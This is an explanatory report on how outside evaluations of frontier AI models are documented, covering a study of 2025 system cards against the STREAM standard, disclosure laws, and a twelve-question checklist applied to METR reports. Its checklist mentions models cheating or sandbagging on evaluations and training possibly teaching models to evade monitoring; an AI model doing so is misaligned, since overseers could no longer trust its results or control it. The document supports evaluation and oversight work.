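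The governments had still not settled what evaluators should share or how flexible report templates should be when their network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare, but one designed for biology questions would poorly suit a three-week investigation of a company's monitoring.

### How three 2025 system cards compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how much of this information developers were publishing. It covered the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies published nothing, or too little to compare.

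STREAM has 28 criteria, but normally no more than 23 apply to one test because some are alternatives. For example, one group is for tests graded by people and another is for tests graded by software. A system card partly satisfies a criterion if it includes the minimum information, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of the further details STREAM recommends.

Two of the three authors scored most tests independently, though only one scored Gemini's at first. All three then discussed the scores and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

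| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The companies could have done much better by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one card, and eight of those were fully satisfied for at least one test. For a virology test that all three companies used, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

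A report needs to specify which version of a test was used, because omitting this can change what a result seems to show. On the virology test, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been too close to saturation to show the difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's system card, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

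Google compared Gemini's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of people, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

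Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had recalled textbook facts or planned difficult steps. Publishing one redacted question would have made this clearer, with little risk of helping an attacker or letting a later model learn the test.

No card satisfied the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the thresholds combined into an overall judgement. A developer whose model crossed four of ten thresholds could therefore still call the risk low without contradicting anything it had published.

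The study has important limits. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, and the companies had published their cards before STREAM existed. The authors acknowledge that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. A simple count weights every criterion equally, though a missing model version can do more harm than a missing forecast. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed and recommended repeating the comparison on newer ones. Their figures are a baseline for spring 2025 and do not describe system cards in late 2026.

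### What the law requires

Laws and official codes are mostly about what developers must do. They give readers much less help with what an outside evaluator should write.

| Rule | Who must do what | From when | Disclosure of untested areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign its safety chapter must arrange outside evaluations of their highest-risk models, with exceptions, and report to the EU's AI Office | The underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and enforcement powers in August 2026 | No public list required, but a developer must justify using no outside evaluator |
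| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, including the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved | January 2026 | No specific duty, but developers must describe and justify redactions as far as they safely can |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must publish safety information, along similar lines to SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | No specific duty |
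| White House Accord | The six companies that signed pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026, voluntarily | None |

The European code comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

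As the international network notes, the code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test conditions) and reproducibility (the result comes out the same when someone repeats the work). An evaluator that can't show one of these should report that gap. The full report goes to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

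The word "extent" in California's law is broad enough that a developer could give the evaluator's name, access and exclusions, or write just one sentence saying that outsiders had tested the model. The law doesn't require developers to use an outside evaluator before release. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, so a small company with a capable model may have fewer duties.

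Illinois may go further by requiring deep access for auditors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed as a bill, and describes such access as becoming "a legal obligation". Access would help with evaluators' biggest concern, but it wouldn't by itself make them list the areas they didn't test, which depends on what an audit report has to contain.

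The terms of access can also protect the evaluator's secrets. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The staff expect this to matter most for cyber tests and evaluations by governments. Such an arrangement would let an evaluator safely reuse private questions.

Two other California bills were introduced in 2025. Under SB 813, approved private bodies would certify developers, which would give companies a reason to seek outside review. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would register with the state, which would help readers find out who an auditor is. Neither bill would require anyone to publish what an evaluator left out. A reader who sees a company cite either bill should first check whether it became law.

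The White House Accord is even weaker because it does not specify what form the evaluation must take. A signatory could keep its promise with an investigation lasting two months or two days.

A developer's statement that it complied with SB 53 or the Accord doesn't show that the outside evaluation was thorough or that the evaluator disclosed its gaps. Readers have to check the report itself for both.

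### Twelve questions for a reader

The following questions combine the standards' main requirements. The table applies them to METR's reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. "Cannot be told" means that the known facts about the evaluation aren't enough to answer the question.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it clear which claims the report addresses? | **Met.** Fully automated AI R&D and OpenAI's Critical threshold | **Partly met.** Two written claims, but "dramatically" is undefined |
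| 2. Is it clear how the tested version relates to the released one? | **Met.** METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | **Cannot be told** |
| 3. Does the report state the type of access? | **Met.** It lists what OpenAI provided, including raw reasoning | **Met.** API access |
| 4. Does it state how long the evaluator had? | **Not met** | **Met.** 10 business days |
| 5. Does it identify the tests? | **Met.** METR's usual software suite | **Met.** Five tasks |
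| 6. Does it convey how uncertain the result is? | **Met.** Three very different estimates, none of them robust | **Partly met.** METR calls the work preliminary |
| 7. Does it show how cheating or sandbagging could have affected the result? | **Partly met.** Three ways of counting cheating, but not how many attempts it affected | **Cannot be told.** Alignment was outside the scope |
| 8. Is it clear what result would have changed the conclusion? | **Cannot be told.** METR relied partly on scores it did not publish | **Not met.** No number separates dramatic acceleration from ordinary acceleration |
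| 9. Does it name what the evaluator did not test? | **Partly met.** METR explains that it could not check whether training teaches models to evade monitoring | **Met.** Alignment and compliance with Anthropic's thresholds |
| 10. Is it clear where the main evidence came from? | **Met.** METR's tests, wider trends and information from OpenAI | **Met.** Mainly the model's performance on long, difficult tasks |
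| 11. Are payments and other interests clear? | **Partly met.** METR discloses its free access to OpenAI's models elsewhere | **Met.** METR worked under an unpaid agreement |
| 12. Is the developer's control over the text clear? | **Met.** METR needed OpenAI's approval, but changed no conclusions | **Partly met.** Anthropic could edit the text, but readers can't see what it changed |

Adding up the "met" answers would be a mistake, because each question matters more for some conclusions than for others. The duration missing from the Sol report would be easy to add and would help readers judge whether METR had time to repair the faulty tasks. The unpublished benchmark scores matter more, because METR relied on them after its own measurement failed.

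For Opus 5.5, question 8 is the most important. Two readers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether METR's claims were true, if one considers a 1.5-fold speed-up dramatic and the other would require a threefold one. METR could have prevented this by choosing a threshold before it started, or by giving its conclusion for several thresholds.

A check marked "cannot be told" is worth following up. METR or Anthropic could say in a sentence whether METR tested the final version of Opus 5.5. If neither does, a customer can still use the report as evidence about the version METR tested, but should run its own tests before relying on the released version for anything important.
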